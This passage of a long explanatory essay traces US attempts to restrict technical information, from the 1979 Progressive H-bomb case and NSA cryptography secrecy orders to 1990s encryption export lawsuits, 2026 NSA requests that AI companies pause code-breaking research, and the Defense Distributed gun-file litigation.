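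Warren admitted that he couldn't tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports. DeVolpi and colleagues note that foreign visitors had attended a meeting in the same building and could easily have walked into the library. Warren's rule prevented a clerk's error from defeating the government's legal claim, but it could not make the information secret again.

The magazine appealed, and three judges heard the case in Chicago on 13 September. By then the government was also arguing that technical information falls outside the First Amendment because it is not an essential part of expressing ideas. *Scientific American* and several large newspapers filed briefs supporting the magazine.

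### The Hansen letter

The injunction applied to the magazine, its editors, Morland and people acting with them, so it did not stop others from trying to work out the bomb's design. Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, had been running a contest as a hobby. The winner would be the first hydrogen bomb design that the Department of Energy classified. Hansen wrote a long letter to Senator Charles Percy that described his own design and asked why the government had not prosecuted prominent scientists for disclosures he considered worse than Morland's.

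The department classified the letter. On 15 September the government obtained an order against the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley that planned to print it. The next day another newspaper, the *Press Connection* in Madison, printed it in full. On 17 September the Justice Department announced that it would drop both cases, citing the letter's publication. The appeal court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article, unchanged, in its November issue.

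The letter was a poor substitute for the article. Morland later listed several obvious errors in it, including a design feature that could never have worked. If the government's real concern had been the accuracy of Morland's account, as it had told Warren in June, the letter gave it little reason to drop the case. Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, thinks the government backed out because it might have lost, and notes that doing so let it keep the born-secret rule. The magazine's lawyers had objected to the withdrawal on 24 September, telling the appeal court that if the government could drop a case whenever it became awkward, courts might never review the law.

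The appeal judges never ruled on the statute, the harm test, the intent requirement or the idea of a secret compilation. Lawyers can still cite Warren's reasoning, but it comes from a trial judge's preliminary order that a higher court set aside. The Justice Department investigated possible crimes and announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone. Still, the government had kept the article out of print for more than six months without having to prove its case at a full trial.

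### How the lawsuit confirmed the article

People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or correct published information, and the lawsuit did both. Before it began, DeVolpi and colleagues could tell that Morland's layout was plausible, but not whether it resembled a real weapon. Then the directors of the two main weapons laboratories and several senior officials stated publicly, under oath, that the article was sensitive and broadly accurate. The government admitted in a closed filing that its lawsuit had confirmed the information was "essentially correct".

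The four physicists complained about this to Senator John Glenn, and the Department of Energy classified their letter as well. Seven newspapers later printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The government's censors also removed page references from one of Postol's statements but mistakenly left them in an identical list attached to another, so a reader could compare the two and see which pages mattered.

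Morland used the case to improve his description of the design. Reports published during the dispute helped him correct some details. Afterward, he read the censored court papers and learned that he had named the wrong kind of radiation and misunderstood how it worked. *The Progressive* printed a full page of corrections a month after the article. Without the lawsuit, its readers would probably have had only the flawed version and no official indication of whether it was accurate.

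Unlike in 1979, the department didn't try to block publication when the physicist Kenneth Ford later wrote a history of the hydrogen bomb, though its reviewers asked for extensive changes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections*. Ford published the book over their objections, and after the *New York Times* reported the disagreement, it went to the top of Amazon's nuclear physics list.

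## Government attempts to keep cryptography research secret, 1978 and 2026

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes. Then university researchers and private inventors began to design strong ciphers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's communications, used the patent system to keep some of this work secret, and later asked researchers to let it read their papers before publication. In late 2026 it asked AI companies to pause research on breaking encryption. Congress has never passed a law making information secret because it concerns cryptography, as it did for nuclear information, so the agency has had to rely on laws written for other purposes and on voluntary cooperation.

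### How the Invention Secrecy Act works in practice

Congress first allowed secrecy orders on patent applications in 1917, as a wartime measure. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended the power into peacetime, though Congress never explained why, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). President Truman had proclaimed a national emergency in December 1950, and orders issued during it needed no yearly renewal until March 1979, six months after the emergency ended.

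When the committee reported, the Patent Office chose applications for review with the help of a classified list of sensitive fields drawn up by a board of the armed services. Technical staff in the army, navy or air force then read the applications. The Patent Office could point out that someone had already published an invention, but it could not refuse an agency's request for an order. The law bases each order on the opinion of the agency's head, but the defence agencies had delegated that judgement to much more junior staff.

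An order also stops the inventor from seeking a patent abroad without permission. In 1950, a navy patent lawyer explained to Congress why patent applications needed such secrecy, using the example of a paint that kept warships' hulls clean. He said he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to work out how to make it within a reasonable time, but a patent application for it was "a book which tells the complete story".

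A secrecy order can also remain in effect after the information is declassified. In 1963 the government placed one on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles used in the F-111 aircraft. The air force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because destroying 27,000 pounds of secret scrap would have been expensive, but the order stayed in force until February 1975.

The number of orders in force rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years. By the early 2020s it was back to about 6,000. Many of these orders cover work by government employees and defence contractors, who would have had to keep it secret anyway.

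Compensation has been rare. The House Committee on Government Operations heard that inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders that the armed services board requested. The department denied ten of them and settled eight, five of those only after the inventor sued. The department also argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government chose not to buy. As of 1980, no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate or whether the act was consistent with the First Amendment.

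### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

Academic cryptographers first ran into trouble in July 1977, when Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published many of their papers. He warned that publishing on cryptography or discussing it at international meetings might break the arms-export rules. Meyer wrote as a private member, but reporters soon found that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied having prompted the letter, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

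The letter had no legal force, but it delayed research. Three researchers at MIT had just invented RSA, a form of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Thousands of *Scientific American* readers had asked for their paper, but the researchers stopped mailing it while MIT took legal advice, and resumed in December. At a symposium that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' results himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

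In April 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders against two private inventions. One was a data encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios that Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle hoped to sell for about $100.

Both inventors complained publicly, which they could do without revealing how their inventions worked. Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested to the government, and the order on Davida's device ended in June. Nicolai and his partners went to the press and their senator, and got their order lifted in October. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later attributed the Davida order to a bureaucratic mistake, since the material was already public. He described the Nicolai order as a well-meant attempt to hold a line that others had already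 crossed.

The Davida order may also have been improper because the National Science Foundation had funded Davida's work. The House Committee on Government Operations read the act to mean that when a government agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may ask for a secrecy order. The committee specifically called circulating the foundation's applications to defence agencies a misuse of the law. On that reading, the NSA should have had no say if the foundation held rights in Davida's device.

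### Review before publication

Inman had taken over the NSA in July 1977, and unlike his predecessors he argued its case in public. In a speech in January 1979 he warned that open publication could help foreign governments protect their messages from American eavesdroppers and find weaknesses in American codes. He wanted the agency to see papers before publication and was prepared to ask Congress for legal authority over them.

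The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group of academics to look for a compromise. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent.

Some academics and companies submitted papers, and others ignored the request. The agency seldom asked for changes. This may have made the scheme tolerable, but it also means there is little early evidence of whether authors would have suppressed a result they cared about.

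The scheme faced a harder test in 1989, when Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on fast encryption software. The NSA asked the company not to publish, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. One of the paper's reviewers then gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year. The scheme never formally ended, but by then cryptography was an established academic field with its own conferences and many researchers outside the United States, so a private understanding with American universities could control only part of it.

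In January 1987 the US government put a secrecy order on a patent application for a zero-knowledge proof scheme, which lets people prove their identity without revealing the secret they use to prove it. Its inventors, Adi Shamir and two colleagues, worked in Israel and had already lectured on it abroad. The government withdrew the order within about two months.

### The requests to AI companies

In July 2026, AI companies were still openly publishing their attacks on encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other improved on earlier attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

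The companies then made findings that they did not publish. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work, and asked the companies to pause.

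On 2 December the NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the advisory as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption in current use. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

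OpenAI and Anthropic responded with a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement did not mention a pause, and in it the companies defended testing encryption as good practice.

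Reuters reported the next day that the NSA was considering much broader rules. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the version carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that people in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The agency also wanted to see significant code-breaking discoveries first, and wanted limits on customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses.

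These proposals go further than the secrecy orders of 1978. Davida could keep working on his device, though he could not describe it, and nobody proposed to stop him from using a computer. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) reported that the restrictions would also cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research. If AI models refuse such requests, this limit could apply to people who have not signed anything and may not know that the NSA is involved.

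### Who paused, and when

Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused. One source said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Google had reportedly stopped its work in November. Reuters gave no date for OpenAI, saying only that another outlet had reported a recent pause there. But VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

Accounts of the request also differ. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, put OpenAI's pause in November but said the order to stop came only in the week of the NSA's public warning, which is too late to explain a pause that began in October. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, placed the request some weeks earlier, which fits better. Both articles retold other outlets' reporting. Reuters is the better source,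 although its dates still depend on two anonymous people.

If there was a pause, it may not have covered all of Anthropic's cryptography work. On 30 November the company published new results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum methods. It may have finished that work before October, or the NSA may not have asked it to hold the results back. The joint statement says only that the secret weaknesses are unrelated to the published results.

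### The missing legal basis

Nobody has publicly identified a law that requires the companies to stop. Democracy Now! called the NSA's authority unclear, and Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research happens and who sees the results, but his agreement does not give the NSA power over a company that objects.

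Existing laws would cover only parts of the plan. The Invention Secrecy Act applies to patent applications, and a company that wants to keep an attack secret has no reason to file one. The executive order on classification might cover a small team working closely with the NSA, particularly under a contract, but not a company's independent research. Export law could restrict what foreign employees see, but American employees could continue the work. The government could also ask a court to block publication. It would then have to overcome the presumption against prior restraint without the support of a statute like the Atomic Energy Act, although Judge Warren said in 1979 that he did not need one.

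The companies still have practical reasons to cooperate. According to VandeHei, the administration has privately "rejected or pulled back several models", and in June 2026 an export order took two AI models offline. A company that expects to need the government's approval for its next model might agree to a request it could defeat in court. Xerox was in a similar position in 1989.

It is unclear how the NSA would notice a breach. So far it has learned of discoveries because the companies reported them. Research on this scale uses a lot of computing power on a company's own machines, which leaves records. To learn of it independently, the agency would need a right to inspect those records or an employee willing to talk.

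### Foreign researchers and independent discovery

A clearance requirement would affect foreign staff most. AI companies employ experts from many countries, and would have to seek exemptions for them or give the work to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said that the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. The same could happen to a private inventor under the Atomic Energy Act, but the born-secret rule has affected very few people, and cryptography is an international field.

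Foreign laboratories would also remain free to do the research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the cybersecurity researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. One of the agency's sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. But those estimates are for models' general abilities. The gap in code-breaking could be longer, because a laboratory with an equally good model would still have to choose the right problem and use enough computing power on it.

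Cryptographic secrets have lasted for very different lengths of time. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's eavesdropping agency, devised essentially the RSA system in 1973, and the MIT researchers found it independently four years later. IBM designers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish it until 1990. AI probably shortens these intervals. OpenAI and Anthropic made their separate discoveries within months of each other, although they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses.

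Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should withhold dangerous findings while others assess and fix the problem. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and a pause stops friendly experts from trying while adversaries remain free to continue. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is a standard one among cryptographers. Anthropic's attack on HAWK, a scheme meant for the post-quantum era, supports the argument because it exposed a weakness before people depended on the scheme.

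Giving the NSA the first look is also a problem because the agency exploits weaknesses in encryption as well as fixing them. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, cites the 2013 revelation that the NSA had secretly influenced a government standard for generating cryptographic keys. The standards agency later withdrew the algorithm. An outside researcher who finds a flaw can warn everyone who relies on the encryption, whereas the NSA might prefer to keep the flaw for its own use.

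### The case for delay

Delaying publication has a clearer purpose in 2026 than it had in 1978. The government then wanted to keep good ciphers out of use so that it could keep reading foreign messages, and it would have had to suppress them indefinitely. The secret in 2026 is a way to attack ciphers already in use, and it will lose most of its value once those ciphers are replaced. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to replace the ciphers in their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Even if a foreign laboratory finds the same weaknesses within a year, keeping them secret until then could protect a great deal.

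That protection doesn't extend fully to messages sent before the change. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and replacing a cipher doesn't protect copies they already have. Delay helps protect those copies only if their contents go out of date before someone can decrypt them.

The argument is also stronger for withholding a known attack than for stopping the search for new ones. Stopping the search leaves less for a spy to steal, which matters if the companies' security is poor. But organisations are being told to move quickly to new encryption methods, and AI could help check whether those methods are sound. A narrower rule could keep attacks on existing encryption secret while allowing research on its replacements, although the same technique may sometimes work against both.

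Getting people to replace their encryption also requires telling them something is wrong with it. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said after a private briefing that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main older forms of public-key encryption. The joint statement said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics. A foreign laboratory still has to find the attack, but it now has good reason to think one exists and some idea of where to look.

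## Arms-export rules and encryption software in the 1990s

Arms-export law applied much more widely than the secrecy orders of 1978, which affected only inventors who applied for patents. Until 1996 the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) classified most encryption software as a munition, and anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence. By 2000 the government had dropped most of these controls. Three lawsuits had challenged them, but none produced a lasting ruling that they were unconstitutional.

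### How the arms rules work

The Arms Export Control Act lets the president decide which articles and services count as arms. The Secretary of State makes these decisions with the Defense Department's agreement and publishes them as the US Munitions List. Under federal regulations (22 CFR Part 120), a buyer's peaceful purpose does not by itself take an item off the list. A company that is unsure about a product can ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination. Anyone in the business of making listed articles must register, even if they never export.

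The list also covers technical data, which the eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines to include blueprints, instructions and information under an invention secrecy order. The definition excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, as well as basic marketing descriptions.

A defence service is help with a listed article, including training, given to a foreign person. An older text of the rules, archived by the privacy group EPIC, covers such help "whether in the United States or abroad", so an engineer needs the same approval to train a foreign customer's staff in Ohio as to train them overseas.

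Under the arms-export rules, as under the Commerce Department's, revealing technical data to a foreign person counts as an export even inside the United States. The eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* requires a licence for spoken and visual disclosures as well as documents. Under the older text, an expert who merely travelled abroad with technical knowledge in their head had not exported anything.

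Information in the public domain is exempt from the arms-export rules. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available* reproduces the definition, which covers published information available from bookshops, libraries, patent offices or open conferences in the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations (2002) also included fundamental research at accredited universities in the definition.

Arms-export violations carry the same maximum criminal penalties as dual-use export violations, according to Stony Brook University, but civil penalties can be higher. 22 C.F.R. § 127.10 caps them at $1.2 million per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

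### Encryption on the munitions list

In the 1990s the munitions list's entry on cryptography covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". The entry applied regardless of who used the software, so a program for protecting a small firm's email could fall under it as easily as a military cipher. The government said it controlled such products because they would help foreign targets hide their messages from American intelligence.

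The wording also kept encryption software from qualifying for the public-domain exemption. The State Department argued that the exemption applied only to technical data, and that the software was a defence article in its own right, like a tank. A program could therefore remain a munition even when anyone could download it.

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which gave ordinary computer users strong encryption for their email. He gave it away, others posted it online, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether this was an illegal arms export. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging anyone and declined to explain why.

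The release was public, so the government easily noticed it, but by then it could not recall the copies. A prosecution would also have been difficult because the rules defined an export as sending or taking an article out of the country, which doesn't clearly cover posting a file on an American computer for others to download.

### The book and the disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed its permission to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Part Five contained source code (the human-readable text of a program) for several ciphers. The department said the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department said the disk was a munition. He lost two internal appeals and sued in September 1995.

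In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the designation of items as defence articles. Karn argued that the bar applied only to the published list, and that courts could still review a decision that the list covered a particular disk. Richey called that reading "strained and unreasonable".

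The bar did not cover constitutional claims, so Richey also considered free speech. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the source code. He applied the lenient test the Supreme Court had used to uphold a ban on burning draft cards, because the government wanted to keep foreigners from encrypting their messages and did not object to any idea in the code. Under that test, a restriction must serve an important government interest and limit speech no more than that interest requires.

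Karn replied that the ciphers were already available abroad, or were weak enough for the NSA to break. Richey refused to examine either point, on the ground that courts should not second-guess the president's foreign policy judgements. This made the test very easy for the government to pass, since it never had to show that blocking the disk's export would keep the ciphers from anyone.

Richey also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn conceded that typing or scanning the code took more time and effort than using the disk. But someone abroad had to do that work only once. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned books containing the source code of a newer version of PGP, which had been exported legally from the United States, and released a working program.

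### Bernstein's four pages of code

While a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to protest the arms-export rules. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a message into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. Bernstein showed that a hash function could serve as the core of an encryption program. His source code filled less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

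The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in English, and the academic paper describing the method. It dropped its claim to the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, held that source code was speech. That December she ruled that the ITAR licensing scheme for encryption was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

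At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use controls, but most of the restrictions survived. Commerce's new rules expressly counted posting encryption software on the internet as an export unless the poster took precautions to keep foreigners from obtaining it. The rules also denied encryption software several exceptions available to other software, including those for published software, fundamental research and products already available from foreign sources. Printed code remained exempt, though officials reserved the right to restrict pages that a computer could easily scan.

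Patel struck down these rules too, in August 1997, but put her order on hold while the government appealed. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer. Fletcher replied that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could not remove all constitutional protection.

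Because source code could be speech, the licensing rules had to meet the standards for prior restraints, and they did not. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had to decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate danger, as it had argued in 1979 about the hydrogen bomb article.

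Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. It covered a licensing system that applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. It did not hold that all software is speech. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, accepted that Bernstein used code expressively but thought most people wanted it only to protect their messages. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to Snuffle, without striking them down for everyone.

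On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion in Bernstein's favor. The government then changed its rules again, and in April 2000 the court returned the case to Patel without rehearing it.

Mark and Scher rely on *Bernstein* in arguing that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect AI model weights, but they misdescribe the case. The appeal court expressly offered no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, because Snuffle did not involve any, but Mark and Scher write that the court denied that object code is speech. The appeal court also withdrew its own opinion, whereas they say the ruling isn't binding because the government withdrew the case before it reached the Supreme Court. Their conclusion about weights may still be right, but *Bernstein* gives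 it little support.

### Junger's website

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that he might not be able to admit foreign students to his class. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were on its control list. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software.

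In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. Their holding was broader than Fletcher's, which concerned encryption code as cryptographers use it, and no later order withdrew the *Junger* holding.

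*Junger* gave the speaker less practical help, however. The court said judges should consider what code can do when deciding how far the government may regulate it, and told them to use the draft-card test. It added that national security can outweigh speech, but that the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them. Richey had not asked for any such proof. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules passed the test, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new version of the rules. A court again considered when code counts as speech in a 2026 ruling on computer files for printing guns.

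### What the government gave up in 2000

The new version, dated January 2000, let companies export most commercial encryption of any strength after a technical review, and let people post publicly available source code once they had notified the government. It did this mainly through exceptions to the licence requirement, so encryption stayed on the control list. *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), from COGR, an association of research universities, shows that published encryption software still did not qualify for the ordinary exclusion for published software.

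Bernstein kept suing, and in a 2002 statement on the mailing list Politech he complained that cryptographers still had to send software to the NSA before showing it to foreigners. At a hearing that October, the government's lawyer said that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances when she dismissed the case in 2003. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she held that he lacked standing, the legal right to sue, and so did not rule on the current regulations. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) promised to return to court if the government began harassing researchers.

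The Commerce Department still lists strong encryption as a controlled export, and companies must file classification requests or reports for some products. Exports to sanctioned countries and sales of certain products to foreign governments can need a licence. The State Department still treats military encryption as a munition. Since 2021, however, people who publish source code that uses standard cryptography haven't had to notify anyone.

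### Why the government gave way

According to a 2003 news report carried by the mailing list Information Security News, the Clinton administration relaxed the rules in response to the lawsuits. The timing is consistent with that account, since the move to Commerce came as Patel was considering the ITAR scheme, and the administration announced the 2000 changes four months after it lost in the Ninth Circuit. Bernstein's lawyers thought the government kept changing the rules to derail his case.

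The courts had not forced the government to relax its export rules nearly as much as it did. The government had won *Karn*, Patel's 1997 order was on hold, and the Ninth Circuit had agreed to reconsider. The judges who ruled against the government were protecting source code that people used to express ideas, and Fletcher distinguished the flow of scientific ideas from the export of encryption products. The government could have answered her ruling with deadlines, court review and an exemption for academics, but it also freed finished commercial products, which no court had told it to do.

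Commercial pressure explains that part better. American companies wanted to sell one product with strong encryption worldwide, and online shopping and banking had made encryption necessary for ordinary business. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to free most encryption exports. The companies' case was stronger because foreign competitors also sold encryption, so a ban would cost American companies sales without keeping anything secret.

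Easy copying is a weaker explanation on its own for why the government relaxed the controls. PGP, a free program, had spread across borders in 1991 despite the rules, yet the controls lasted almost nine more years because they worked on companies, which had products to ship and much to lose from a violation. The lawsuits probably affected when the government relaxed the controls and how it treated published source code, while business interests and foreign competition explain most of the rest of the change.

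### What the controls achieved

The controls kept strong encryption out of many products. Mass-market software could move from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's easier rules if it met certain criteria, which in practice usually meant a secret key of no more than 40 bits. Software companies accepted these terms. Netscape, for example, offered a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to everyone else.

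A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to try possible keys for a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape, and found the right one in eight days. An intelligence agency could presumably have done it much faster. It is not public how much useful intelligence the NSA got from the weak versions. A foreign government that cared about secrecy could have used PGP instead.

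The rules also discouraged people from speaking. Junger said he had censored his own publications for fear of breaking the rules. The Ninth Circuit cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors said they had good reason to keep quiet about their complaints because they depended on the officials who granted licences.

Many web servers and browsers continued to support the weak export ciphers after the rules requiring them ended, so that they could still connect to old software. In 2015, 15 years after the US government stopped requiring weak encryption for export, researchers published two attacks that exploited this support, FREAK and Logjam. Someone who could intercept a connection could trick modern software into using export-grade keys and then break them. The attacks worked against Americans as well as foreigners.

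## Computer files for printing guns

The encryption cases ended without settling how far the First Amendment protects code that people want mainly for what it does. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, has been fighting over that question since 2013. Officials have tried to restrict the files under arms-export law, the Commerce Department's dual-use rules and a New Jersey criminal law. In February 2026 a federal appeals court ruling in the dispute set out a test for when computer code counts as speech.

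### The order of 2013

Cody Wilson founded Defense Distributed in 2012, hoping that technology would make gun control unworkable, according to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*. In May 2013 the company released files for printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. Days later the State Department told Wilson to take the files down. It considered them technical data under the arms-export rules, and it considered posting them where foreigners could download them to be an unlicensed export.

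Wilson complied, but many people already had copies. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), written by the company's lawyers, reports millions of downloads, though that figure also covers a brief reposting in 2018.

The company sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction so that it could publish while the case continued. A trial judge refused, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the refusal. The majority weighed the harm from each possible mistake, much as Judge Warren had done in 1979. If they wrongly allowed publication, nobody could recall the files, whereas the company's loss from a wrongful delay would be temporary. The majority declined to decide whether the files were speech and whether the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

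This reasoning is more persuasive for designs the company had not yet released than for the Liberator, which was already in circulation. The delay also lasted five years, from the State Department's letter to the end of the case. The dissenting judge objected that the government was suppressing lawful, unclassified information just by invoking national security, under rules that gave officials almost unlimited discretion.

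### The settlement and the move to Commerce

In 2018 the State Department settled with the company and agreed to let it publish the files. The government had won both rulings so far, but a department spokesman said the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably lose on the First Amendment. Washington and several other states then sued to stop the release, and on 31 July 2018 Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked it. He later ruled that the State Department had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, partly by failing to notify Congress before it lifted the control. He did not decide whether the files were speech.

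In January 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms, along with the information for making them, from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Commerce does not normally control published information, so anyone could have removed a gun file from control by posting it online. The department therefore wrote an exception for files posted online. Such a file stays under control if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use it as is to produce a gun, or its frame or receiver, regardless of what a reader might learn from it.

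In March 2020 another federal judge in Seattle, Richard Jones, blocked the transfer of the gun files in a case brought by states that wanted more controls, but the Ninth Circuit overruled him in 2021. The appeal judges held that the bar on court review of the munitions list also covers removals from the list by the State Department. The same bar had helped the government defeat Philip Karn, who wanted fewer controls, in 1996.

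### New Jersey's law

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general separately threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing the files for use by state residents, and pressed the company's internet providers to drop it. Defense Distributed took the files off its website and, from August to November, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

That November New Jersey made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. The law covers Americans sharing these files with each other, which export law had never stopped, and it defines distribution to include displaying, advertising or offering a file. An amendment in 2022 raised the offence from the third degree to the second, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey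 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

Edwards (2026) points out in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that even a host in Florida or overseas could face charges if a New Jersey resident downloads a file. Defense Distributed began screening customers when it resumed online distribution in 2020. It now turns away everyone outside the United States, and people in New Jersey who don't have a federal firearms licence.

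The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files, challenged New Jersey's actions in court. They spent years arguing over which court should hear the case. A Texas judge sent it to New Jersey, the Fifth Circuit held that the transfer was a mistake, and the New Jersey court refused three times to send the case back.

### A test for when code is speech

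On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected Defense Distributed's argument that all computer code is speech. Krause (2026) wrote the opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* for all three judges. She separated two questions that judges often conflate. A court must first ask whether the First Amendment covers an activity, and the government must justify restricting the activity only if it does.

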